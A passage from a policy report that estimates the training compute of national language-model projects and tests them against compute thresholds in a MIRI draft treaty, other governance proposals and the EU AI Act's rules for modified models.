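| EstLLM 8B (Estonian) | Public | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 47.9 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
| FLOR-6.3B (Catalan, Spanish) | Public | BLOOM 7.1B | 6.3 | 140 | 5.3 × 10²¹ | about 35% |
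| AMALIA (European Portuguese) | Public | EuroLLM-9B | 9 | 101 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 2.5% |
| Poro 2 8B (Finnish) | Public and private | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 165 | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 1.1% |
| Poro 2 70B (Finnish) | Public and private | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 165 | 6.9 × 10²² | 1.1% |
| SEA-LION v3 70B (Southeast Asian) | Public | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 200 | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.3% |
| LatamGPT (Spanish, Portuguese) | Mainly public | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 300 | 1.26 × 10²³ | 2% |
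| Salamandra 7B (languages of Spain and Europe) | Public | None | 7.8 | 12,875 | 6.0 × 10²³ | – |
| Solar Open (Korean) | Company in a state programme | None | 12 | 19,700 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Colosseum 355B (multilingual) | Private | Probably Nemotron-4 340B | 355 | 2,500 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | about 30% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss) | Public | None | 70 | 15,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | – |

The Basque figure comes from HiTZ's *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2-FP8*. The token counts for FLOR and Salamandra come from *La Leaderboard* (2025), which compares models for Spanish and related languages. Salamandra's count includes one correction.

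National projects often combine public and private backing. AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Base Model Card* describes a collaboration between a chipmaker's subsidiary and Finnish university researchers that used a public supercomputer. TeleSemana reports that Microsoft has promised LatamGPT $250,000 in cloud credits up to February 2027. At $4 per chip hour, the credits would pay for about 70 percent of a second training run the same size as the first.

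Ukraine's national model is harder to classify, and its computation is harder to estimate. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* reports that the telecom operator Kyivstar is paying for the work and will hand the finished model to the state, with no public money at this stage. The developers are adapting Google's Gemma, but the article gives no model size or token count. The formula still gives a rough bound. Gemma 3's largest version has 27 billion parameters, so training it would take about 620 billion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. That is twice LatamGPT's total, though the Ukrainian model is for a single language whose archives are still partly on paper.

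The figures in the last column vary far more than the choice of method would suggest. Continued pretraining for FLOR used less than a tenth of the computation used for Poro 2 70B, but it added about 35 percent to the base model's training computation, compared with 1 percent for Poro 2 70B. FLOR's percentage is higher because its base model, BLOOM, is a small model from 2022 trained on about 350 billion tokens. A rule that compares new computation with the base model's would be strictest for teams that start from old or modest models and most lenient for those that start from the strongest.

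AMALIA's developers changed the final phase of EuroLLM-9B's pretraining, while the other projects added training to a finished model. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) says the changed phase used the original 40 billion tokens, 60 billion more with better coverage of code, and 1.4 billion of long synthetic text. The formula counts the whole phase as new computation, although about 40 percent of its data was also in EuroLLM's version.

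### Against the thresholds and the largest models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses compute thresholds of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. EU rules use 10²³ and 10²⁵, and California and South Korea use 10²⁶.

Counting only the new run, five of the nine continued-pretraining projects fall below 10²², assuming the Basque team repeated its corpus no more than five times. Poro 2 70B and SEA-LION fall between 10²² and 10²³, and LatamGPT is 26 percent above 10²³. Colosseum falls between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, as do Apertus and Solar Open. No run in the table reaches 10²⁵.

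Including the base model's computation greatly increases most projects' totals. Every project that started from Llama 3.1 70B then comes to between 6.3 and 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whether its developers added 4 billion tokens or 300 billion. Colosseum would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, since Epoch AI estimates that its base model, Nemotron-4 340B, alone took 1.8 × 10²⁵.

The largest models used much more computation than any in the table. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, including OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 80 times the computation for Apertus, the largest run in the table, and about 4,000 times what LatamGPT's developers added. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

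Figures for the newest models are less certain. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips but gives no FLOP count. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 such chips would supply about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so a run of a few months would use more computation than Grok 4's. In a statement quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including training after pretraining. A commenter replied that the strongest Claude models may still have taken more.

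backslashN considers Anthropic's figure bad news for agreements based on counting computation, because very capable models may soon fit within clusters that nobody monitors. The worry has some support at the national scale. The same blog post that tested LatamGPT found that Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 82.9 on the Spanish reasoning test on which LatamGPT scored 45.8. Newer methods and data plainly count for a lot. If drafters respond by lowering their thresholds, the new limits will come closer to the range where national projects work. There is still plenty of room, since LatamGPT's added training is about 800 times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP.

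A low threshold would also affect many more developers than a high one, though nobody knows exactly how many. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds, but warns that for a level like 10²³, the total number of published models could easily be four times higher.

### What a threshold buys in text

For a team planning a project, the useful question is how many tokens a threshold leaves room for. Turning the formula round gives

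D = C ÷ (6 × N)

| Threshold (FLOP) | Tokens at 8 billion parameters | Tokens at 27 billion | Tokens at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 208 billion | 62 billion | 24 billion |
| 10²³ | 2.1 trillion | 617 billion | 238 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 21 trillion | 6.2 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 208 trillion | 62 trillion | 24 trillion |

A limit of 10²³ FLOP would hardly constrain a language project training a model with 8 billion parameters. The Estonian team had 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian and could have trained on them about 240 times before reaching the limit, long after repetition had stopped helping. At 70 billion parameters, the limit falls within the range of token counts these projects use, allowing SEA-LION's 200 billion but not LatamGPT's 300 billion.

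LatamGPT would have stayed below the compute limit at its earlier planned size. Brookings, the Washington think tank, described it during development as a model of around 50 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 300 billion tokens would have taken 9 × 10²² FLOP. The run went over the limit because the team chose a larger base model, not because of how much Latin American text it collected.

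SEA-LION also used most of its computation on text in widely spoken languages and on code. AI Singapore lists a combined 6 billion tokens of Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which is 3 percent of the training mixture. Training on them took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. English and code made up 45 percent of the mixture and took 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. A limit of 10²² FLOP would easily have allowed the training on Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the three languages with the thinnest coverage, but not the replay of English and code that keeps a 70-billion-parameter model from forgetting what it has learned.

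The same limits would also allow developers to train some models from scratch. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, which by the formula took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. SEA-LION's developers used the same amount to continue pretraining a model ten times the size. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP on new computation would therefore permit either run.

### How far off the estimates can be

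When a project publishes its parameter and token counts, the formula is rarely the main source of error. It omits the comparison of each token with earlier ones in the text, which adds about 8 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama with sequences of 8,192 tokens and more with longer sequences. Many teams also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This can repeat up to the whole forward pass, raising the operations the chips perform for each token from 6 per parameter to as many as 8. If the whole pass were repeated, LatamGPT's run would come to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A rule would need to specify whether repeated operations count.

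Freezing weights reduces the computation per token. For the German, English and Bavarian model, whose developers trained only about a fifth of the weights, it falls from 6 floating-point operations per parameter to about 4.4.

Misreported data can cause much larger errors. *La Leaderboard* gives token counts in billions and lists 12,875,000 for the Salamandra models. At face value, the 7-billion-parameter version would have used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4. This can be checked against the 602,000 chip hours that the same source lists for the model. Chips of that generation could perform at most 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The token count must be a thousand times too high. With 12.875 trillion tokens, the result is 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP and a believable utilisation of 28 percent.

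Estimates from chip hours alone are less reliable. *La Leaderboard* lists 1.46 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 8B. At 40 percent utilisation, that would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the 7.2 × 10²³ that the formula gives. Either the chips ran at 14 percent of their peak or the hours include work outside the main run. Estimates for models whose developers publish neither figure are even less reliable. In Epoch AI's own test, its method of inferring computation from benchmark scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than four for one DeepSeek model.

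The largest omission is the computation used outside the final training run. The Estonian project used about 100,000 GPU hours, and 11 percent of them went to training the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its 2024 research computing budget on the final training runs of released models, and the rest on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Generating synthetic data can take substantial computation by itself. Upstage used open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens for Solar Open. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 30 billion active parameters would need 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP to generate that many tokens, which is about a fifth of the computation for Solar Open's pretraining.

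If LatamGPT's final run was also about a tenth of the project's computation, the whole project used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether it crossed a given threshold would then depend on whether the rule counted a single run or the whole project.

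## What a draft treaty would permit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an example of an agreement that the United States and China, and later other countries, could sign to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence. The agreement would let people keep using existing models. Its limits apply to new training and depend on how much computation the training uses and whether it starts from an existing model. The draft has no separate term for continued pretraining, but its definitions determine how the agreement would treat it.

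### How the definitions classify continued pretraining

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the run that first optimises the parameters on large datasets, before any adaptation to a task or field, and post-training is any run after that. This definition of post-training is much wider than the one developers normally use, which covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant.

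Another sentence in the definition also counts any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect as post-training, which removes most of the remaining doubt. A team that continued the pretraining of an existing Llama or Qwen model would therefore be doing post-training, whatever it called the work and however many tokens it used. The drafters don't have to separate continued pretraining from fine-tuning, which would have required an arbitrary token cutoff.

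The draft counts operations in the format the developer used or as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever number is higher. Chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but if a developer switched to 8-bit training, each 8-bit operation would still count as a full operation.

### The limits, applied to real projects

The draft would let anyone carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP without approval. Above that level, which the draft calls the Monitored Threshold, a government would have to report the run in advance and obtain approval. The draft would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

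The table applies these limits to one hypothetical run and eight real ones, as if developers were starting them after the agreement took effect.

| Run | Starting weights | New computation (FLOP) | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Existing model | 4.8 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Poro 2 8B | Existing model | 7.9 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Poro 2 70B | Existing model | 6.9 × 10²² | Needs approval |
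| SEA-LION v3 70B | Existing model | 8.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| LatamGPT | Existing model | 1.26 × 10²³ | Banned |
| Colosseum 355B | Existing model | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Salamandra 7B | Random | 6.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Solar Open | Random | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Apertus 70B | Random | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

LatamGPT is over its limit by about a quarter, and its developers could have complied by training on 238 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. Colosseum is over by a factor of 53, so a modest change to the plan would not have been enough to comply. Salamandra used nearly five times as much computation as LatamGPT, but its developers could have gone ahead if the inspectors agreed, because they started from random weights.

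SEA-LION's compliance is less certain than the table suggests. The draft counts operations "done", which presumably includes those that a team repeats to save memory. If SEA-LION's developers had repeated the whole forward pass, their total would have been 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the draft would have banned the run even though the finished model would have been the same.

Under the draft, a training run that breaks the limits without authorisation from the agreement's technical staff is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence. This presumption applies equally to a Latin American language project that used a quarter too much computation and to a secret attempt to build the most powerful model in the world. Other countries may then take "Protective Actions", which range up to cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and outside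 emergencies governments must try measures such as sanctions first. Those conditions would surely protect the language project.

### Why a new model gets ten times as much computation

Scher and colleagues give their reason in a note to the article on training. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each by the middle of 2025. Many of these have published weights. An authority can't stop people from using copies they already have, but it can stop them from making large modifications, because those take a lot of computation on chips that inspectors can monitor.

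The lower limit for existing models makes sense when those models are strong. A new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have less than a sixth of the training computation of Llama 3.1 70B, while a developer who added 10²⁴ FLOP to Llama would be building on everything it can already do. If the aim is to keep anyone from going much beyond the models that existed when the agreement began, further training of those models needs the tighter limit. At 10²³ FLOP, a developer could add about 1.6 percent to Llama's training computation.

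The reasoning behind the lower limit for existing models fails for weak ones, because the limit is the same however little computation went into the model. BLOOM 7.1B, the 2022 model from which the Catalan and Spanish model FLOR was adapted, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The draft would let a team add no more than 10²³ FLOP to it in one run, but use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model from scratch. A government that wanted a long training run would therefore have a reason to start from scratch, and would end up using more computation than if it had been free to adapt an existing model.

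The thresholds are guesses, as their proposers admit. In a November 2025 post, MIRI says nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model, and therefore recommends caution. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, perhaps faster. MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, so any limit had to allow for better methods by then. Under the draft, the technical staff can revise the thresholds, but the United States or China can veto the changes. In an emergency, the staff's director can change a threshold immediately for up to thirty days.

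The separate limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, appears in the treaty text in an appendix to the report. The main text describes only the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 refers readers elsewhere for the appendices. An official who read only the main text would conclude that a run like LatamGPT's needed approval, when the treaty text bans it.

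The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training also fits the draft's hardware rule less well than the other limits do. The draft requires any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation, and they consider two years impractical for a violator. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone could break the post-training limit within a few months on hardware that the draft leaves unmonitored.

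### Getting a run approved

The teams behind Poro 2 70B and SEA-LION would both have needed approval. The procedure begins with a report to the Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the agreement. The report must contain all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Officials may examine the data on site or through a secure system, and their access is supervised and logged. If a government does not give them enough access, they may refuse the run for that reason alone.

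This duty appears to cover only the data for the new run. A Finnish team would have to show inspectors its Finnish, English, code and mathematics data, but not the text Meta used to train Llama, which the team has never seen. The inspectors would therefore know what data the team had added but very little about the data Meta had used.

Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and both must be present at the training facility. Either can refuse or demand changes. For Poro 2 70B, this would have meant American and Chinese officials at a supercomputer in Finland. Many governments pay for national models because they do not want a foreign power to be able to cut off their access to AI. Under the draft, all but the American and Chinese governments would need the consent of two foreign powers to train a model of this size.

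Inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. In its post, MIRI describes the list as a way to catch forbidden research, because monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, while a newer algorithm would suggest that somebody had broken the research restrictions. Replay, learning-rate warm-up and vocabulary extension are all established methods and would presumably be on the list. But the draft's definition of AI methods includes tokenizers and data selection. If researchers in Singapore found a better way to split Burmese into tokens after the agreement took effect, they could not use it in a monitored run until the technical body had approved it.

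Once training starts, the technical body may ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It can approve small changes to the procedure in advance, so that a team does not need new permission each time it adjusts a setting. If the model shows worrying abilities, the technical body can pause that run or every run of the same type. It may also test finished models, but other governments would not get access to them without the owner's permission. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site.

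The draft sets no deadline for a decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated a training run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked, but governments could appeal against excessive delay. That version also gave oversight to a council of 15 countries, ten of them elected, while the later draft begins with a council of two. A small country would have had some chance of a seat on the larger council, but it can join the later one only if the United States and China invite it.

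### Exceptions for safe activities

A banned project might still go ahead under the carve-out clause, which lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exception. An exception may permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

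The examples do not include national language models, and it isn't obvious that such models belong with them. Unlike a self-driving system, which does one thing, LatamGPT is a general model that can write code, answer questions about chemistry and talk about Chilean cooking. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the exceptions as for specialised training, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". Supporters of an exception for LatamGPT would have to argue that the run changed Llama only slightly, since it added 2 percent to Llama's computation, used mostly ordinary text as new material, and produced a model no better than Llama at general reasoning. The director could accept that argument under the words "other activities", but would not be obliged to.

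The clause also omits the separate 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training, mentioning only runs above the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. LatamGPT's run falls in the second range, where an exception would give it a presumption of approval, but it is also a post-training run that another paragraph bans outright. The sensible reading is that a power to permit very large runs includes a power to permit smaller ones. Because the treaty gives two rivals a veto, it should state this explicitly.

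### Successive runs on the same model

The draft treaty text applies its thresholds to a "training run". It has no provision for adding runs together and does not specify when one run ends and the next begins. In the main text, Scher and colleagues describe the restriction as one on "total training FLOP", which might suggest a running total for each model.

LatamGPT's developers could exploit this without deception. If they split their 300 billion tokens into two runs of 150 billion, each would take 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, and inspectors could approve both. Such a split need not look artificial. SEA-LION's developers trained first on 64 chips of one type and then on 128 of another, and the draft has no test for whether that was one run or two.

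Inspectors would notice such a plan if each part exceeded 10²² FLOP, since they would have to approve each one and could refuse the second. Nobody reviews runs below that level, so a developer could put a model through a hundred runs of slightly less than 10²² FLOP each, adding almost 10²⁴ FLOP in total, without filing a report. The article on chips forbids countries from splitting up a cluster or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but the article on training has no equivalent rule.

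Two other provisions might help. One is a general promise by countries not to allow activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. The other restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but stopping a training run and restarting it is not really research. It would be better to count all the training done on a model, and on the models it was built from, since the agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to establish which models were built from which.

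The draft counts computation from separate runs together in one case, because its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers train many trial versions to find good settings. If inspectors treated all of the Estonian project's 100,000 GPU hours as a single search, the total would be about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, assuming the same efficiency as the final run. The project would then need approval, although its final run alone was well below 10²² FLOP. The definition probably doesn't cover all those hours, since much of the work had other purposes, but the draft doesn't define "large-scale".

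Some ways of improving a model do not count toward the limit. Generating synthetic text does not change any parameters, so it isn't training. The Estonian team used arithmetic to add part of Meta's instruction training to its own weights, and this apparently isn't training either, because no learning takes place. The same reasoning would let a team train several copies of a model separately, each below the limit, and then average them.

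### Who made the base model

Under the draft, it makes no legal difference who made the base model. Meta would face the same limit of 10²³ FLOP in continuing to train Llama as a university in Santiago would, and Switzerland would face it in continuing to train Apertus. Each government is responsible for the training within its own jurisdiction. Further training would not count as pre-training even if the model had passed from one country to another. If Singapore adapted Llama after the agreement took effect and Thailand then adapted the result, Thailand would get its own allowance of 10²³ FLOP, as would the next country.

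The original developer may have an advantage over outsiders with models created after the agreement. The date rule would not apply to these models, so the limit would depend on when pre-training had ended. A developer could take an unfinished version of its own model, train it further on a large amount of code or Khmer text, and argue that this was still pre-training. DeepSeek's programming model began from an unfinished version in this way. If the argument succeeded, the limit would rise from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders normally receive only finished weights, so they could not make this argument.

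Enlarged models raise a similar problem even when the base model is old. The developers of the German, English and Bavarian model inserted eight new layers into Llama, which were then trained for the first time. Most people would call the result a modified Llama. The draft does not specify how much of a network a developer has to replace before it counts as a new AI, which would have a limit ten times as high.

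### How other proposals count inherited computation

The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and uses a per-run count, which includes only the computation of the new run. A cumulative count would add the computation that went into the base model. Llama 3.1 70B alone took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cumulative count at the same limit would have banned every adaptation of that model, including a Basque one that used 4 billion tokens.

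*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay arguing against developing superintelligence, proposes a cumulative count with a much higher limit. Its *Appendixes* define a model's training compute as all the computation that could have affected its output, traced back until a person made a significant change to the input. For a fine-tuned model, the total is the computation used for the original model, the fine-tuning, and the data preparation. Trial models that people looked at and discarded do not count.

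The chapter *How to not build AGI* sets the initial limit at 10²⁷ FLOP and requires developers to report totals above 10²⁵. LatamGPT, at 6.4 × 10²⁴, would fall below both. Colosseum would come to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ if its base was Nemotron-4 340B, so Domyn could train it but would have to report it. The reporting rule would also cover very small projects that started from a large model. A team that trained Nemotron-4 on one billion tokens of Maltese would have to report a total above 10²⁵, although its own training used about 2 × 10²¹.

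Splitting a training run would be pointless under a cumulative count, because the computation from every part goes into the same total. Developers would also have little need to split runs, because the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is so high. A developer could add almost 8,000 times LatamGPT's computation to Llama before reaching it. Most of the world's largest training runs would also be legal.

The bigger difficulty is calculating the total computation used in training. Aguirre counts the training of any larger model that supplied synthetic data to a smaller one. The Estonian mixture contained text generated by Mixtral, so the Estonian total would have to include Mixtral's training as well as Llama's. Many companies do not publish how much computation they used to train their models, and text from those models is now spread across the web. A national team could therefore report its own FLOP to within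 a few percent but lack a reliable estimate of the total.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FLOP as measuring the calculations "invested in a training run". This seems to mean a per-run count, but it leaves unclear whether computation inherited from a base model counts. The proposal's ban begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. LatamGPT would be legal on either reading, but Colosseum would be legal only if the base model's computation were excluded. A treaty would need to specify whether that computation counts, because the legality of the largest adaptations depends on it.

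Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only four specify a compute threshold, and only the MIRI draft has a separate numerical limit for post-training. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, bans training above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires a licence above 10²⁵. It also requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, without setting a FLOP threshold for them. Regulators applying this rule would not need to decide how to count the base model's compute, but they would need to decide what counts as an increase. The Estonian project greatly improved Llama's Estonian, while LatamGPT's developers used more than fifty times as much computation and gained little over Llama even on Latin American culture. If better Estonian counts as an increased capability, the smaller project would need a licence and the larger one might not.

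## How existing laws treat further training of a published model

The European Union and California both regulate AI models partly by the computation used to train them, but neither bans a training run for being too large. A developer who crosses a threshold has to publish documents, assess risks or report accidents, but may continue training. These laws matter to anyone drafting a treaty because European officials in particular have had to decide when a team that further trains somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result.

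### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places the main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider can be a public authority or an organisation outside the EU. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A public research centre that gives its model away may be able to argue that its activity is not commercial.

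The Act mentions that people may modify a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses a relative count, which compares the new computation with the computation used to train the original model:

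new computation > ⅓ × original training computation

The Commission chose a relative threshold because a large model would reach a fixed one much sooner than a small model trained on the same text. If the modification leaves the model's size unchanged, the rule amounts to a comparison of token counts. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens at each size, so a team could train any of the models on another 5 trillion before reaching the threshold.

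The rule treats large and small models alike, but models built on older bases are more likely to exceed its threshold. FLOR, a Catalan and Spanish model built on a model from 2022, is just over the threshold at about 35 percent, while LatamGPT's developers used 24 times as much computation as FLOR's and reached only 2 percent. The rule probably doesn't cover FLOR anyway, because its base, BLOOM 7.1B, falls below the Commission's usual minimum for a general-purpose model.

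The European Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. Seven of the nine continued-pretraining projects compared earlier used more than that, including Portugal's AMALIA and the smaller Finnish model. Only FLOR exceeds the threshold in the final rule. In its answers to common questions, the Commission now expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

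### LatamGPT with and without Meta's figures

If the original developer hasn't disclosed how much computation went into the base model and the team can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third rule with a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for base models with systemic risk, which are mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

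LatamGPT's status depends on which line applies:

| What the developers know | Line (FLOP) | LatamGPT's new computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.26 × 10²³, or 6 percent of the line | Not a provider |
| Nothing about Llama's computation | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.26 × 10²³, or 3.8 times the line | Provider |

Poro 2 70B and SEA-LION would also exceed the fixed threshold. None of these teams should have to use it, because Meta publishes Llama's parameter and token counts, and the Commission's annex recommends estimating training compute as six times their product. A team that started from a model whose developer kept the token count secret could fall in the second row of the table.

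The fixed thresholds are the lowest that the one-third rule would normally produce for each class of model. For example, a third of the computation behind a systemic-risk model is normally more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the model took more than 10²⁵. A team therefore gains nothing by claiming ignorance, and it has a reason to prefer a base model whose developer publishes the figures. But if the developer withholds them, the team may face a much lower threshold than the one-third rule would set. For a base model that took just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the fixed threshold is about a hundredth of that amount.

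Becoming a provider would be a minor burden for a project like LatamGPT. Its duties would cover only the modification, so its developers would have to describe the 300 billion tokens they trained on, but not the 15 trillion Meta used. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation, but the Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence has such a clause, so national models built on Llama probably can't use the exemption.

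*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) also points out a timing problem. Developers who put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Someone who significantly modifies one of these models now may have to meet provider duties before the original developer does. Endal and colleagues, who advise businesses on compliance, consider it unclear how this should work.

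### Colosseum, just under the line

Domyn's Colosseum 355B comes much closer to one third. If its base was Nemotron-4 340B, which took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold is 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Domyn's 5.3 × 10²⁴ is 30 percent of the base model's compute. Using the 8 trillion training tokens that NVIDIA gives for the base model instead lowers its compute to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raises Domyn's share to almost 33 percent. By that calculation, Domyn trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and stopped about 50 billion short of the threshold.

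The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, which is far more than the gap between Colosseum and the threshold. Two engineers estimating in good faith could therefore disagree about whether Colosseum crosses it.

The answer would matter more for Domyn than for LatamGPT, because Nemotron-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and so counts as a systemic-risk model. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version takes on the duties for that class. If the further training used more than one third of Nemotron-4's computation, Domyn would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Below one third, it would have neither these duties nor the ordinary ones for the model. If Domyn could not estimate Nemotron-4's computation, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and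 Colosseum would be well above it.

### Small runs that change a model a lot

The one-third threshold is only an indication. The Commission assesses case by case whether the model has changed significantly. Endal and colleagues object that some changes can alter a model's behaviour or risks with little computation. They cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would count a change to a model's core architecture as substantial. The German, English and Bavarian model with eight extra layers would meet that description, although its developers added only about 1 percent to the computation used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

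LatamGPT did much worse than Llama 3.1 70B at reasoning in Spanish. That looks like a significant change in capabilities, and the Commission does not require the change to be an improvement. It makes sense for a documentation law to cover a decline, because customers choosing a model need to know what it does worse, but a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models would have no reason to cover one.

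### Who does the training

The EU's treatment of further training, unlike the MIRI draft's, depends heavily on who does it. The Commission considers everything the original provider does after starting its large pre-training run to be part of the same model's lifecycle, so the one-third rule applies only to training by anyone else.

Moonshot's continued pretraining of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens roughly doubled the computation used to train the model. Under the Commission's approach, Moonshot would apparently still have the same model and would have to keep its documentation up to date. An outside team that did the same to the published weights would use about three times the Commission's compute threshold for outside modifiers. The Commission might argue that a run of that size is a large pre-training run in its own right, a question its definition leaves open.

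Further training done on behalf of a model's original provider counts as the provider's own. This could matter to a government that adapts a model together with the company that made it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, later guidance from the Commission's AI Office also considers who has operational control over the resulting system.

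### Counting a model's whole history in the EU

The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model. EU law uses cumulative training compute to decide how heavy a provider's duties are. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total has capabilities comparable to those of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, although the provider can argue against this.

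When a developer starts from existing weights, the total training computation includes the computation that produced them. If a team continued training Llama 3.1 70B, it would become a provider after 5 trillion tokens, when its own training passed one third of the computation used to train the original model. After about 8.8 trillion tokens, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP and the team would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

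The Commission is fairly specific about what else belongs in the total:

- Computation behind merged weights counts. The Estonian team added half of Meta's instruction training to its model by arithmetic, so its total would include that training.
- Generating synthetic text counts if the text is not publicly accessible, including any text the developer discards. Upstage's 4.5 trillion generated tokens would add roughly 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP to Solar Open's total unless the company published them.
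- Public synthetic text does not count, so the Estonian team could ignore the computation Mixtral used to write the textbooks in its mixture.
- Repeating operations to save memory does not count. Under the MIRI draft, these repeats might have pushed SEA-LION over its limit.

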